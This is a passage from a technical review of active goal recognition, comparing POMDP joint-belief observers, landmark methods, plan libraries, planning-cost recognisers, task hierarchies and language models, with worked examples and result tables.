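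When readings are continuous, such as exact coordinates, almost every simulation produces a reading that the tree doesn't yet contain. Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) that beliefs in the tree can then collapse to one particle, and that no amount of computing time corrects the resulting plan. They use weighted particles to avoid this, and Zhang and colleagues adapted one of their algorithms. Even with good beliefs, a search that adds a branch for every new reading produces a wide, shallow tree, a problem that *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) addresses.

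On the grids, exact updates are fast enough to repeat in every simulation, and Zhang and colleagues run 100 simulations before each move. But their searches were shallow, looking ahead only eight steps on average on the small grids and four on the large ones. In the hardest setting, the observer starts ten cells from the actor and would need at least five steps to bring it into view if the actor stood still, so a four-step search would end before the observer first saw the actor.

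### Finding the actor or learning its goal

Zhang and colleagues also tested a much simpler, greedy rule, in which the observer always moves towards the actor's most likely position. This rule uses the joint belief but does no planning. It did better than the tree search except when the observer started close to the actor. When they gave the tree search the same distance-based reward, it still did worse than the greedy rule. They suggest that the search was too shallow, because the observer gets strong evidence only when it sees the actor.

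The actor's most likely position isn't always the best place to look. The greedy rule of looking there is still appealing, because an observer close to the actor will probably also see its next few moves, which are evidence about its goal.

Suppose an actor is travelling along a road that forks towards two equally likely goals, green and purple. Whichever goal it wants, there is a 60% chance that it is still on the shared road and a 40% chance that it has taken the branch towards that goal. The observer has a perfect sensor but can watch only one place.

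| Place watched | Chance of seeing the actor | Information about position | Information about goal | Expected sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared road | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0 | 0.500 |
| Green turning | 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.625 |

The greedy rule picks the shared road, which is the better choice for finding the actor but gives no information about where the actor is going. Watching the green turning will usually reveal an empty road, but seeing it empty still raises the probability of purple to 62.5%.

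If the observer can follow the actor after finding it, looking at the shared road first may still be better in the long run, because the observer will then see which way the actor turns. A search that looks far enough ahead includes this benefit in the value of the first look, but a reward for the next step alone leaves it out.

Zhang and colleagues tried to get both benefits by adding to the sum of squares a term for uncertainty about the actor's state, so their results don't show how well the sum works alone. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used a similar mixture of rewards to train their observer policy.

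### Ruling out goals with landmarks

An observer can also choose informative looks without calculating probabilities. Another paper called *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) uses landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. If the only way to the airport passes the library, being at the library is a landmark for reaching the airport.

In one example, the police are looking for a terrorist who may leave the city by plane, train or bus. They can set up only one roadblock, so they need to find out which exit the terrorist will use. A program lists the landmarks for each goal and picks one shared by as few goals as possible. Here it picks the library, which is a landmark only for the airport. An automated planner then works out how to check the library, in this case by sending a drone. If the drone sees the terrorist there, the program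 concludes that the destination is the airport, because no best route to either station passes the library.

Seeing nobody at the library doesn't rule out the airport as the goal, since the terrorist may not have reached the library yet. Unlike the landmark test, which can't lower a goal's probability partway, the joint belief would lower the airport's probability by an amount that depends on how likely the terrorist was to be at the library by then.

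Choosing by landmarks can also mislead. Suppose everyone going to the airport must pass the library, and one of two equally short routes to the station passes it too. The library is then a landmark only for the airport, but an agent seen there could still be going to the station. Shvo and McIlraith call ruling out the station in such a case "weak", and use this kind of elimination mainly to choose what to check. A separate goal recogniser then infers the goal. The recogniser used for their main results produces probabilities, so only the choice of where to look is made without them.

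They tested the method on 15 problems in each of seven domains, including computer intrusion, package delivery and a grid with locked doors. They scored each observer by the share of the actor's actions still to come when it settled on the right goal. Active observers scored higher in every domain, by 5.5 to 21.8 percentage points. In the grid, active observers scored 51.7%, compared with 40.2% for passive ones. When the regular observations stopped partway through, passive observers could not narrow the list of possible goals any further, while active ones eventually found the right goal.

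The comparison gives the active observer an advantage, though, because it received everything the passive one did plus the results of its own tests. The experiments also ignored the time those tests would take. All the actors followed optimal plans, and the observations contained no errors.

Another of their experiments shows why the plan's aim must be chosen carefully. Shvo and McIlraith lifted their usual ban on actions that could interfere with the actor's plans, and the planner produced plans that eliminated goals by making them impossible. The observer could change locks and steal keys in the grid, or shut down servers in the intrusion problem. These actions shortened the list of possible goals only by changing what the actor could achieve.

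### Observers with work of their own

Araya-López and colleagues acknowledge the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a well-designed problem should reward what the observer does with it. Amato and Baisero take this approach, giving the observer a job of its own and rewarding it for recognising the goal only if it then helps the actor.

In their corridor, which is longer than the one used above, an actor walks to one of 21 doors and waits there. Only the observer can open the doors. Opening the right door while the actor is waiting at it earns 100 points, and any other attempt loses 100. At each step, instead of trying a door, the observer can work or look at the actor. Working earns 10 points and looking loses 2, so looking leaves the observer 12 points worse off than working.

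Amato and Baisero computed a policy with SARSOP, a solver for ordinary POMDPs, and compared it with three variants. In one, the observer automatically saw the actor at every step. In the other two, they added a million-point penalty, for trying to open a door in one and for working in the other, so the observer gave up one of its tasks. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 episodes for the corridor and their room with task stations.

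| Variant | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Free observation | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Both tasks, ordinary observation | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Ignoring the actor | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Ignoring its own work | 68.1 | 53.3 |

The observer lost only 8% of the possible reward in the corridor, and 2% in the room, by not seeing the actor all the time, because it chose when to look. In the corridor, it worked for the first few steps and then looked. If the actor was waiting at a door, the observer opened that door. Otherwise, it went back to work and checked again later.

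An early look usually reveals little because the actor has not yet done much. If the actor starts in the middle of the corridor, a look after one step will usually show only whether it is going left or right, which leaves ten doors. After five steps, there is a 52% chance that it is already at its door. In the room, the observer worked until the actor should have been nearing its last station, then went to find it. The observer helped at steps 13 to 16, compared with 12 to 14 when observation was free.

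An observer rewarded for the sum of squares at every step would look earlier, because it gains from knowing the goal sooner even if it can't yet use that knowledge. The right reward depends on what the recognition is for. Amato and Baisero's approach values information by its use, but someone has to set those values by hand, and different values would produce different behaviour.

Their solver also computes a plan in advance for the beliefs it might encounter, and it could not handle versions of their problems with more than about 6,000 states. The room has 6,084 states, and the 20 × 20 grid with three goals would have 7.68 million, since the plan has to cover the observer's position as well as the actor's. Amato and Baisero suggested planning during the episode instead, using methods such as tree search.

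### A robot that fetches parts

*Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) applies online planning to a robot that helps a worker build insect hotels, small wooden shelters for insects. The two types of hotel have four parts in common, and each also needs two parts of its own. Some parts are missing from the worker's table, and the robot has to fetch them without being told which type the worker is building.

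The robot doesn't know at first which parts are available, which the worker has already used, or which hotel the worker wants. It can use a step to look, which loses 0.5 points. Bringing a part earns 2 points under ideal conditions but loses 10 if the robot doesn't have enough information. Because of this penalty, the robot tends to bring common parts first and wait for more evidence before choosing a type-specific one.

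In the main test scenario, the worker was building a type A hotel, and three parts were missing: a yellow one that both types need, a dark green one for type A and a black one for type B. The robot watched for a while, brought the yellow part, watched again, then brought the dark green part and left the black one. It used the POMDP's model of how each type of hotel is built to link the parts it saw in use to the parts it should fetch, without being given a rule for this.

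Saborío and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times in simulation, and the worker completed the hotel every time. A run took 344 seconds on average. The robot spent 192 seconds searching for and delivering parts, and the worker spent 227 seconds waiting, about two-thirds of the total. They attribute the delays to slow planning and cautious movement. They have also run the system on a physical robot, but these figures come from the simulator, which gave the robot the true positions of parts with artificial noise added.

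Separate tests varied the sensor's accuracy, starting from 50%, at which a reading carries no information. These tests used smaller hotels with three common parts and one type-specific part, and averaged results over 100 runs per setting. With 256 or more simulations per step, two planners consistently finished the hotels even when accuracy was very low. Better sensors and more simulations both raised the total reward. RAGE, a planner that concentrates on actions likely to be relevant, did substantially better than POMCP, the standard tree search that follows one simulated state at a time.

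Finishing the hotel is weak evidence that the robot recognised the goal, because a robot that fetched every missing part would also let the worker finish. The robot's choice of the dark green part over the black one is better evidence, but it comes from one scenario repeated 20 times. Saborío and colleagues didn't compare their robot with one that fetches everything, so it isn't clear how much time the recognition saved or added.

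The robot also had trouble when the worker's behaviour provided little evidence. If the worker was slow or inactive, the robot brought missing parts regardless of progress. If all the type-specific parts were missing, the robot couldn't learn the type by watching, since the worker had none of those parts to pick up. It then brought one of them and watched whether the worker used it. If the worker didn't, the robot brought a part for the other type.

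## Comparison with plan libraries, planning costs and language models

Most goal recognisers work from whatever record of the actor's behaviour they are given, without choosing where to look, and many keep no estimate of the actor's location. How much this limits them depends on why the record has gaps.

### Two meanings of partial observability

Suppose a camera reports at each of ten steps and detects the actor only at steps 2 and 10. In the POMDP literature, this record contains ten observations of a hidden state, eight of them non-detections. In much of the goal recognition literature, it would contain two observations and be called 20% observable. The second kind of record leaves out the eight empty reports and the step numbers, so the first cannot be recovered from it.

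Masters and Vered recommend using "observability" only for how much each observation reveals about the state, and "missing" for gaps in the sequence. In their terms, a recogniser that receives a tenth of an actor's exact positions has full observability but many missing observations.

The usual test sets create gaps in the record by deleting actions at random. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* uses a set in which each action is kept with a fixed probability, such as 30%. A recogniser can safely ignore random deletions, but not the gaps that arise when an actor moves out of view. A method can therefore do well on the standard tests and still fail to use much of a moving observer's evidence.

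| Method | What it takes in | What it computes | Gaps | Non-detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan library | Actions, and a list of known plans | The probability of each plan | Some versions allow for unseen actions | Evidence, if an action was due and the observer would have seen it |
| Abstract hidden Markov model | Noisy positions, and a hierarchy of policies | A joint probability of position and policies | Predicts across them | Needs an extra term in the sensor model |
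| Planning costs | Actions or positions, and a planner | How much each goal's best plan must stretch to fit the record | The planner fills them in | Ignored |
| Inverse planning | Every state the actor passes through | The probability of the actor's moves under each goal | None expected | None expected |
| Task hierarchy | Actions, and rules for splitting up tasks | The probability of each task | A fixed chance of missing any action | The same for every action |
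| Language model | A written description of the problem | A score for each goal | The model has to work out that actions are missing | Not supplied in the tests so far |
| Joint belief | A report at every step, and the observer's position | The probability of each state and goal | Predicts across them | Evidence that depends on where the observer stood |

### Plan libraries

A plan library lists the ways an actor might pursue each goal, usually as a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks. The recogniser looks for the plans that best match the observed actions.

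In 1999, Goldman, Geib and Miller described how an actor might work through such plans. In their model, presented in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013), the actor has a set of pending actions that it could do next. It does one, which may make new actions possible, and then chooses again. The actor can switch between several plans, and the model treats the failure to observe an action as evidence.

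Suppose an actor is making either tea alone or tea and toast. Each item the actor wants always has one pending action, and the actor picks among the pending actions with equal probability. An observer that sees every action sees three tea-making steps in a row. This was certain if the actor wanted only tea, but had a probability of 1/8 if it also wanted toast, so the odds on tea alone rise by a factor of 8. If the toaster is out of sight, the actor may have made toast between the visible steps, and only the delays between those steps can help distinguish the two goals. The pending set gives the probability of each action, but the observer also needs a sensor model to judge whether an action it didn't see could still have happened.

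*Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (Pynadath, 2013), based on work with Wellman from 2000, represents plans as a grammar. Its rules expand a plan into smaller plans, much as grammatical rules expand a sentence into phrases. The probability of each rule depends on the state of the actor and its surroundings. For example, a driver's plan to "keep driving" might be more likely to expand into "overtake" when there is a slow lorry ahead. Pynadath applied the method to traffic monitoring and air combat.

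Geib and Goldman's later system PHATT (2009) also uses a plan library to keep probabilities over goals. Zhang, Ip and colleagues list three weaknesses of this approach: the recogniser has to enumerate the library's plans, at least implicitly; the library doesn't fully describe what each action requires and changes; and the recogniser can't explain an action that isn't in any plan.

A plan library is the better choice when actors follow known procedures, such as a maintenance checklist, and the observer sees most of their actions. It can represent a required order of steps even when another order would be just as short. It works poorly for an actor crossing open ground, where there are too many possible routes to list.

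### The abstract hidden Markov model

Methods for inferring an actor's state and plans together from noisy observations have existed for more than twenty years. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2011; first published in 2002) represents an actor by a hierarchy of policies. Each policy chooses a policy on the level below and keeps it until the lower policy ends. The lowest level chooses single movements.

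Their main example is a building with eight rooms, two wings and four exits. The top policy is to leave the building by a particular exit, the next is to leave the current wing by a particular door, and the one below that is to leave the current room by a particular door. The observer keeps a joint distribution over the policy at every level, the actor's position, and which policies have just ended. In the terms used earlier, the top policy is the goal g, and everything else in the distribution belongs in the hidden state s.

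The intermediate policies have to be in the state because position and final goal may not be enough to predict the next move. Two people in the same room may both be heading for the north exit, one through the room's east door and the other through its west door. If each has already chosen a door, their next steps depend on that choice.

Extra levels could make the table enormous. With ten levels and four options at each, there are about a million combinations of policies for every position. Bui and colleagues avoid most of this growth by proving that once the observer knows the current policy at one level, and when and where it began, the policies above it provide no further information about those below. For example, if the observer knows that someone is leaving a room by the east door, knowing which exit of the building they want doesn't improve the prediction of their next step in the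 room.

The observer doesn't know when and where the policies began, so the method samples these times and positions. Each particle holds a history of positions and of when policies ended, along with an exact distribution over the policies given that history. For ten levels with four options each, this distribution needs nine linked tables of 16 entries. Combining sampling with exact calculation in this way is another use of Rao-Blackwellisation, and it reduces the problem of disappearing goals because one particle can assign probability to several goals. Resampling can still leave the filter with too few different histories.

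In a simulation of the building, the method's error was about a fifth of an ordinary particle filter's with the same number of samples. Each sample took about twice as long to process, but the method needed only about an eighth of the computing time to reach the same accuracy. On real camera data, it needed about a fifth of the time.

The real data came from six fixed cameras covering most of a corridor, a laboratory and two offices. As one person walked towards the left exit, the probability that they would leave by it rose. It stayed roughly level while the person was in the laboratory, where the model had the same policy for everyone. It fell when the person came out and turned right into an office, then approached 1 as they went back to the left. When the person was at a computer in the laboratory, "using it" and "passing through" started out equally probable, and "using it" became more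 probable as the person stayed put. The demonstration shows that the system could run in real time, but Bui and colleagues show its output for two people's paths and give no recognition rate.

Their sensor model is P(o | s), which omits the observer's state u because the cameras never moved and u was constant. If a camera moves, the same report can mean something different at each step, so the model has to become P(o | s, u). The prediction step doesn't change, but a moving observer must recompute the sensor model as it moves, assume that its movements give no clue to the actor's goal, and decide where to go.

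A limited view also makes non-detections much more important. The camera system's sensor model spreads each reported position over nearby cells but has no entry for an empty view. This omission matters little when six cameras cover most of the floor. But an observer that sees 25 of 400 cells will usually see nobody, so without such an entry it could learn nothing from most of its observations.

Bui and colleagues assume that each policy's choices depend only on the actor's current state. *A General Model for Online Probabilistic Plan Recognition* (Bui, 2003) gives policies an internal memory, so the model can represent a wider range of plans. Either version suits an observer that needs to know the actor's next step as well as its final goal. If the goals have no intermediate stages, the plain joint table is simpler.

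### Planning costs

A recogniser based on planning costs needs no library. It asks a planner how much an actor would have to go out of its way to fit the observations under each goal. With equal priors, Ramírez and Geffner's formula from 2010 gives:

P(g | o) = α × exp(−β × Δ(g)) / (1 + exp(−β × Δ(g)))

As before, β sets how strongly the extra cost Δ(g) counts against goal g. The factor α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Masters and Sardina's single-observation version calculates Δ from only the actor's starting point and latest position:

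Δ(g) = cost(start, o) + cost(o, g) − cost(start, g)

Suppose an actor starts at a crossroads on an open grid, with the green box six cells east and the purple box six cells north. The observer sees the actor one cell east of the crossroads. Reaching the green box from there takes five more moves, six in total, so its extra cost is 0. Reaching the purple box takes seven more, eight in total instead of six, so its extra cost is 2. With β = 1, the fraction in the formula is 0.5 for green and 0.119 for purple. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.81 for green and 0.19 for purple.

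The formula scores the whole journey so far, so the recogniser has to start from the original prior each time. If it used 0.81 as its new prior and scored the same position again, it would reach 0.95 with no new evidence. Masters and Vered found that papers often don't make clear whether their recognisers keep the original prior or update it.

The single-observation version needs a known starting point, which a moving observer may not have. Zhang and colleagues therefore adapted it for the passive recogniser in their experiments. Before any sighting, it keeps the prior. At each later sighting oₜ, it compares the actor's position with its position o′ at the previous sighting:

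Δ(g) ← Δ(g) + cost(oₜ, g) + steps since o′ − cost(o′, g)

The planning costs to each goal can be computed in advance, so an update takes only a few additions. The update also doesn't need the path between sightings, because it uses the number of steps in place of the actor's unseen actions.

The first sighting only provides a point of comparison. As later ones arrive, the cost from each intermediate position enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

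Δ(g) = cost(latest sighting, g) + steps since first sighting − cost(first sighting, g)

The final score therefore depends only on the first sighting, the latest one and the time between them. An actor that walked towards purple and came back gets the same score as one that stood still for the same amount of time.

Time out of view can raise the leading goal's probability even when the actor gets no closer to that goal. Suppose the actor in the example disappears and reappears in the same cell four steps later. Both extra costs rise by 4, to 4 and 6, and the probability of green rises from 0.81 to 0.88. The same fault lets an actor raise the leading goal's probability by walking in circles.

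In the running version, what the observer saw during those four steps has no effect, so the probability of green stays at 0.81. Suppose the observer watched the road east and saw nobody, and that it would have missed an actor heading for green 10% of the time and one heading for purple 90% of the time. Multiplying green's 0.81 by 0.1 and purple's 0.19 by 0.9, then rescaling, would lower the probability of green to 0.32.

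Planning costs are the better choice when a problem has too many objects for a table of states but a planner can still find good plans. They also suit an observer that has a few reliable sightings but no record of where it looked between them.

### Does modelling missed sightings take exponentially more computation?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a passive recogniser could model the effects of missing observations, but say this would have an "exponential computational cost". They attribute this to the growth of the model, but give no derivation.

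A recogniser that scores every possible path separately has far more to score as the gap gets longer, because the number of paths multiplies with each step. A planner doesn't have to list them. It can treat each pair of actor state and time step as a point on a larger map and search that map for the lowest-cost route. If the sensor is perfect, the planner removes every point where the observer would have seen the actor.

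With an imperfect sensor, the planner can convert probabilities into costs. The cost of each move is minus the logarithm of its probability, minus the logarithm of the chance that the sensor would report nothing there. The lowest-cost path is then the most probable one. On the 20 × 20 grid with four headings, four moves and three goals, a gap of 20 steps requires at most 384,000 checks. Doubling the gap doubles this maximum.

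Computing the joint belief's predictions over 20 steps takes the same number of multiplications. Both calculations cover the same states and moves, but the joint belief adds up all the paths to each state, while the other calculation keeps only the best one.

Adding up the probabilities of all paths for each goal is more accurate than comparing only the best ones. In the corridor, after the sensor on cell 4 stays silent, the best path for L has probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. In the best path for R, the actor hasn't reached cell 4, which has probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Comparing only these two paths gives L a probability of 0.889, but the exact value is 0.762.

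So the claim holds for some ways of extending a cost-based recogniser, but not all. A careless encoding could cause exponential growth. Classical planners describe a state by a list of true-or-false facts, so adding a separate fact for each of n missed sightings could multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. Using a single clock instead avoids this. Problems with many objects can have exponentially many states anyway, but the joint table is then just as large.

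The stronger argument for the joint belief is that a cost-based recogniser needs much the same computation to model non-detections properly. It has to estimate where an actor with each goal might be, and the joint belief contains that estimate.

### Inverse planning when the state is visible

Inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009, infers an actor's goal by assuming that the actor plans its actions and reasoning backwards from them. When the observer can see the actor's state, inverse planning is a special case of the joint update.

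Suppose each observation reveals the state exactly. The sensor model is then 1 for the true state and 0 for all others, so the correction removes every entry of the joint belief except those for the observed state. There is only one possible previous state as well, so the sum in the prediction has only one term. What remains is:

bₜ(g) ∝ bₜ₋₁(g) × P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, g)

The observer multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability, given that goal, of the move it has just seen, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Its own position doesn't matter, and with three goals it stores three numbers instead of 4,800.

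If the view is always clear, this method is the better choice because the full table would give the same answer with more computation. An observer that sees the actor only some of the time can combine both methods. While it sees the actor clearly, it needs only the short update. When the actor disappears, the observer starts a table from the last known state, and the possible positions spread out from there. The next clear sighting reduces the table to one state, but the goal probabilities still reflect what the observer learned during the gap.

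### Recognition over task hierarchies

Zhang, Ip and colleagues (April 2026) combine the hierarchy of a plan library with a planner. Their hierarchical task network contains rules, called methods, for splitting a task such as making soup into smaller tasks. The planner builds plans from these rules as needed, so nobody has to list the plans in advance.

Their model of how a goal leads to a record has three stages. The actor first chooses methods, with lower-cost ones more likely under the Boltzmann rule. It then orders the resulting actions by repeatedly picking one at random from those it can do next. Finally, the observer has the same chance of detecting each action completed so far.

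Averaging over how far the actor might have got favours shorter plans. Suppose the observer has seen every action so far, and these actions fit the start of both a 9-step and a 19-step plan. If every stage of progress is equally likely, the chance that the actor has reached this point is 1/10 under the first plan and 1/20 under the second. This doubles the odds of the shorter plan relative to the longer one.

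Adding up the probabilities of all possible plans would take too long. Instead, for each goal, the method divides the probability of a plan that fits the observations by the probability of the plan the actor would otherwise be expected to follow. An ordinary planner finds the lowest-cost plan in each case, which may not be the most probable one. The method scores at most five candidate goals and gives no probability to any others.

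The main test has more than 1,000 possible meals, made from 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts. The comparison method, an earlier recogniser by Höller and colleagues, returns a single goal without a probability. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found the right meal.

| Record | Method | 20% of plan | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete so far | Earlier recogniser | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
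| Complete so far | Three-stage model, first choice | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| Complete so far | Three-stage model, top three | 19.8 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 96.3 |
| One action in five deleted | Earlier recogniser | 4.0 | 22.0 | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| One action in five deleted | Three-stage model, first choice | 4.9 | 21.8 | 59.5 | 66.0 |
| One action in five deleted | Three-stage model, top three | 15.0 | 54.4 | 92.2 | 93.4 |

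Zhang, Ip and colleagues emphasise the top-three results, but three guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer. When only first choices are compared and the record is complete, the new method does better early on and worse from 60% onwards. It also takes an average of 23.9 seconds per case, compared with 5.1. The researchers attribute the later losses to the test data, for which planners had generated lowest-cost plans. A simpler version of their method that scores plans by cost alone also does better late in the plan.

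The ranking is still useful to an observer that can act on several possibilities. With a complete record, an average of about three candidate meals still fitted at the 80% point.

The probabilistic model also allows for actions unrelated to the goal. When the researchers edited a record of someone making spaghetti carbonara so that the cook also added milk to a second pan, the earlier recogniser inferred that the cook was making vanilla pudding as well. When they had the cook add spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation. In theory, the new model still assigns some probability to carbonara in both cases. The researchers could not fully test this because they had no planner that could insert unrelated actions into a plan.

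This approach suits structured tasks such as cooking and assembly when the observer sees most actions. It suits a moving observer less well because it uses a fixed probability of detecting an action. Chopping on a hidden worktop should be harder to detect than chopping in front of the camera, and both probabilities should change as the observer moves. The final stage of the model could include these varying probabilities, but the planner would then also have to track where each action happened.

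### Language models as recognisers

A language model can attempt goal recognition without a plan library or a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (May 2026) gives each model a formal description of the available actions, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. "Zero-shot" means the model gets no worked examples or training for the task. The model must score each goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then name the goals tied for the highest score and explain its choice.

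The tests covered stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by lorry, and robots moving containers at a dock. The comparison method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks, here the actions it requires, that appear in the record. A recogniser counts as accurate if the true goal is among those it names. Precision gives less credit when the recogniser names more goals, so a correct goal in a list of four earns a quarter of a point. All figures are percentages.

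| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

With few actions visible, GPT-OSS was more accurate than the landmark method partly because it named more goals, an average of 4.9 compared with the landmark method's 1.3. Naming more goals also lowered its precision. The effect is clearest on the campus problems, which have only two candidate goals. GPT-4o was 100% accurate there with a tenth of the actions visible, but it named an average of 1.9 goals.

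GPT-OSS improved as it received more evidence, whereas GPT-4o ended almost where it started. The models' explanations suggest why some of them struggled. GPT-4o often mentioned a relevant fact that its scores didn't reflect. The prompt asked for scores before explanations, so the models couldn't work through the evidence in writing before scoring. Asking for explanations first might help, but the paper didn't test this.

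The language models had particular trouble with missing actions. If a record omits the step that picks up a block, the next step looks impossible, and the prompt didn't specify that actions could be missing from the middle of the record. GPT-5.4 sometimes inferred the missing action, GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same score, and Qwen rejected one sequence as impossible and stopped. These failures are partly due to the prompt, since recognising a goal requires information about how the observations were produced.

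The language models received no non-detections or observer positions, so the results don't show how well they would use this information. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.4, the strongest commercial model in the test, so its scores are not an upper limit on what language models can do.

A language model is the better choice when the goals are easiest to describe in words and nobody has built a model of the task. For long runs of noisy readings, it makes more sense to have the language model propose goals or estimate how likely an action is, and to use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. That update can't depend on the order in which the candidate goals are listed, whereas the tested language models tended to neglect goals in the middle of the list.

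### Tests that share a planner's habits

All these comparisons depend on where the test actors come from. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, argue that the standard test sets reflect the biases of the planners that generated them. A planner may always choose the same plan from several equally good ones, so a recogniser can do well on the test but fail with an actor that chooses a different plan.

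A February 2026 paper used a planner that returns several plans for the same goal. In one block-stacking example, the planner generated five plans, and the researchers deleted half the actions from each. The landmark recogniser identified the goal from only one of the five incomplete plans.

They then generated five versions of each problem in an established test set and chose a threshold for how many versions the recogniser had to solve. The table shows the average percentage of the recogniser's named goals that were correct, counting a problem as a success only if it met the threshold.

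| Share of actions seen | At least one version solved | All five solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 13 |
| 50% | 90 | 54 |
| 100% | 95 | 93 |

Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that the recogniser suffers from planner bias, but the last row makes that less clear. When the recogniser sees every action, the five versions differ only in the plan, and requiring it to solve all five has almost no effect. The large drops appear when the versions also differ in which actions were deleted. Making five versions of a single plan, each with different actions deleted at random, might produce much of the same drop, but the experiment didn't test this.

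Their advice to test several plans for each goal is still sound and also applies to the joint belief. In Zhang and colleagues' grid experiments, every actor follows the best path on its private cost map. Actors that hesitate, explore or choose differently between equally good routes would be a harder test of the observer's actor model.

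## Measuring how early and how reliably the goal is recognised

A robot that has to fetch a part gains little from recognising the worker's goal just as the worker finishes. It gains little more if it recognises the goal early and then changes its mind. Zhang and colleagues therefore score their observers mainly by convergence, the share of the episode that is left once belief in the true goal has passed a threshold for good:

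convergence = (T − τ) / T

T is the number of steps in the episode, and τ is the first step from which the probability of the true goal stays at or above the threshold until the episode ends. If there is no such step, the convergence score is 0. In a 20-step episode where τ is 12, the score is (T − τ)/T = 8/20 = 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues take this measure from *Towards Online Goal Recognition Combining Goal Mirroring and Landmarks* (Vered, Pereira and colleagues, 2018). *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) used an earlier version that counted the remaining observations. Its episodes had between 20 and 76 observations, so recognising the goal halfway through scored 10 in the shortest and 38 in the longest. Dividing by T removes this difference, but an observer that needs a fixed number of steps still scores higher in longer episodes. For example,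 one that needs six steps to recognise a goal scores 0.4 in a 10-step episode and 0.7 in a 20-step episode.

The grid experiment uses a threshold of 0.5. The observer starts below it, at about 0.33, because the three goals are equally likely at first. If there were only two equally likely goals, the observer would start exactly at the threshold and could score 1 without learning anything, so a test with two goals needs a higher threshold.

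### What each score leaves out

Zhang and colleagues also report two simpler measures. The success rate is the share of episodes that end with more than 50% probability on the true goal. The final probability is the average probability of the true goal at the end of an episode. The table compares the three scores on some invented 20-step episodes with three candidate goals.

| Probability of the true goal | Convergence | Success | Final probability |
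|---|---|---|---|
| 90% from step 4 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 51% from step 4 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.51 |
| 90% from step 4, except for 45% at step 19 | 0 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 33% until step 19, then 100% | 0 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 45% from step 4, with less on each other goal | 0 | No | 0.45 |

Convergence gives the same score to an observer that was right almost throughout and to one that learned the goal only when it saw the actor arrive. The second observer has the highest final probability in the table. The success rate ignores timing, and it counts the last episode as a failure even though the observer ranked the true goal first from step 4. A success rate below one third therefore doesn't mean an observer did worse than guessing.

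Convergence can also be identified only in hindsight. At step 12, the observer can't know that its belief will stay above the threshold, so it can't use τ to decide when to act.

A failed episode has a convergence of 0, so average convergence equals the success rate multiplied by the average convergence of the successful episodes. Dividing average convergence by the success rate therefore separates how early an observer recognises goals from how often it does so.

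Other studies use measures that ignore timing. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) reports accuracy, the number of goals a method names, the share of named goals that are correct, and the computation required. Studies also define accuracy differently. The 2026 paper uses the share of problems in which the method infers the right goal, while Abdelwahed and colleagues also give credit for every wrong goal that the recogniser rejects. With ten candidates, a recogniser that names a single wrong goal scores 80% under the second definition, because it correctly rejects eight of the ten.

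### The grid experiment

Zhang and colleagues used grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. The observer started 3, 5 or 7 cells from the actor on the small grid, and 3, 5 or 10 cells away on the large one. For each of the six settings, they generated ten random obstacle layouts with five tasks per layout, giving 50 cases. Each task had three randomly chosen candidate goals, one of which was the true goal. The actor followed a private cost map, as described earlier. The observer could move through obstacles, but they blocked its view. The episode ended when the actor reached its goal.

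The experiments compared four methods. Random viewing moves the observer at random, and search-and-follow looks for the actor and then follows it. Both infer the goal with the passive recogniser. The other two, the greedy method and the tree search described earlier, keep the joint belief.

Each cell of the table gives convergence, success rate and final probability, in that order.

| Grid and starting distance | Random viewing | Search-and-follow | Greedy | Tree search |
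|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 cells | 0.12 / 24% / 0.51 | 0.26 / 66% / 0.75 | 0.35 / 82% / 0.87 | 0.39 / 82% / 0.86 |
| Small, 5 cells | 0.03 / 12% / 0.42 | 0.14 / 46% / 0.62 | 0.27 / 76% / 0.82 | 0.22 / 70% / 0.76 |
| Small, 7 cells | 0.03 / 18% / 0.44 | 0.09 / 34% / 0.53 | 0.24 / 68% / 0.78 | 0.21 / 66% / 0.76 |
| Large, 3 cells | 0.21 / 28% / 0.52 | 0.31 / 54% / 0.70 | 0.45 / 80% / 0.85 | 0.51 / 86% / 0.90 |
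| Large, 5 cells | 0.09 / 16% / 0.43 | 0.12 / 24% / 0.49 | 0.31 / 70% / 0.79 | 0.30 / 60% / 0.72 |
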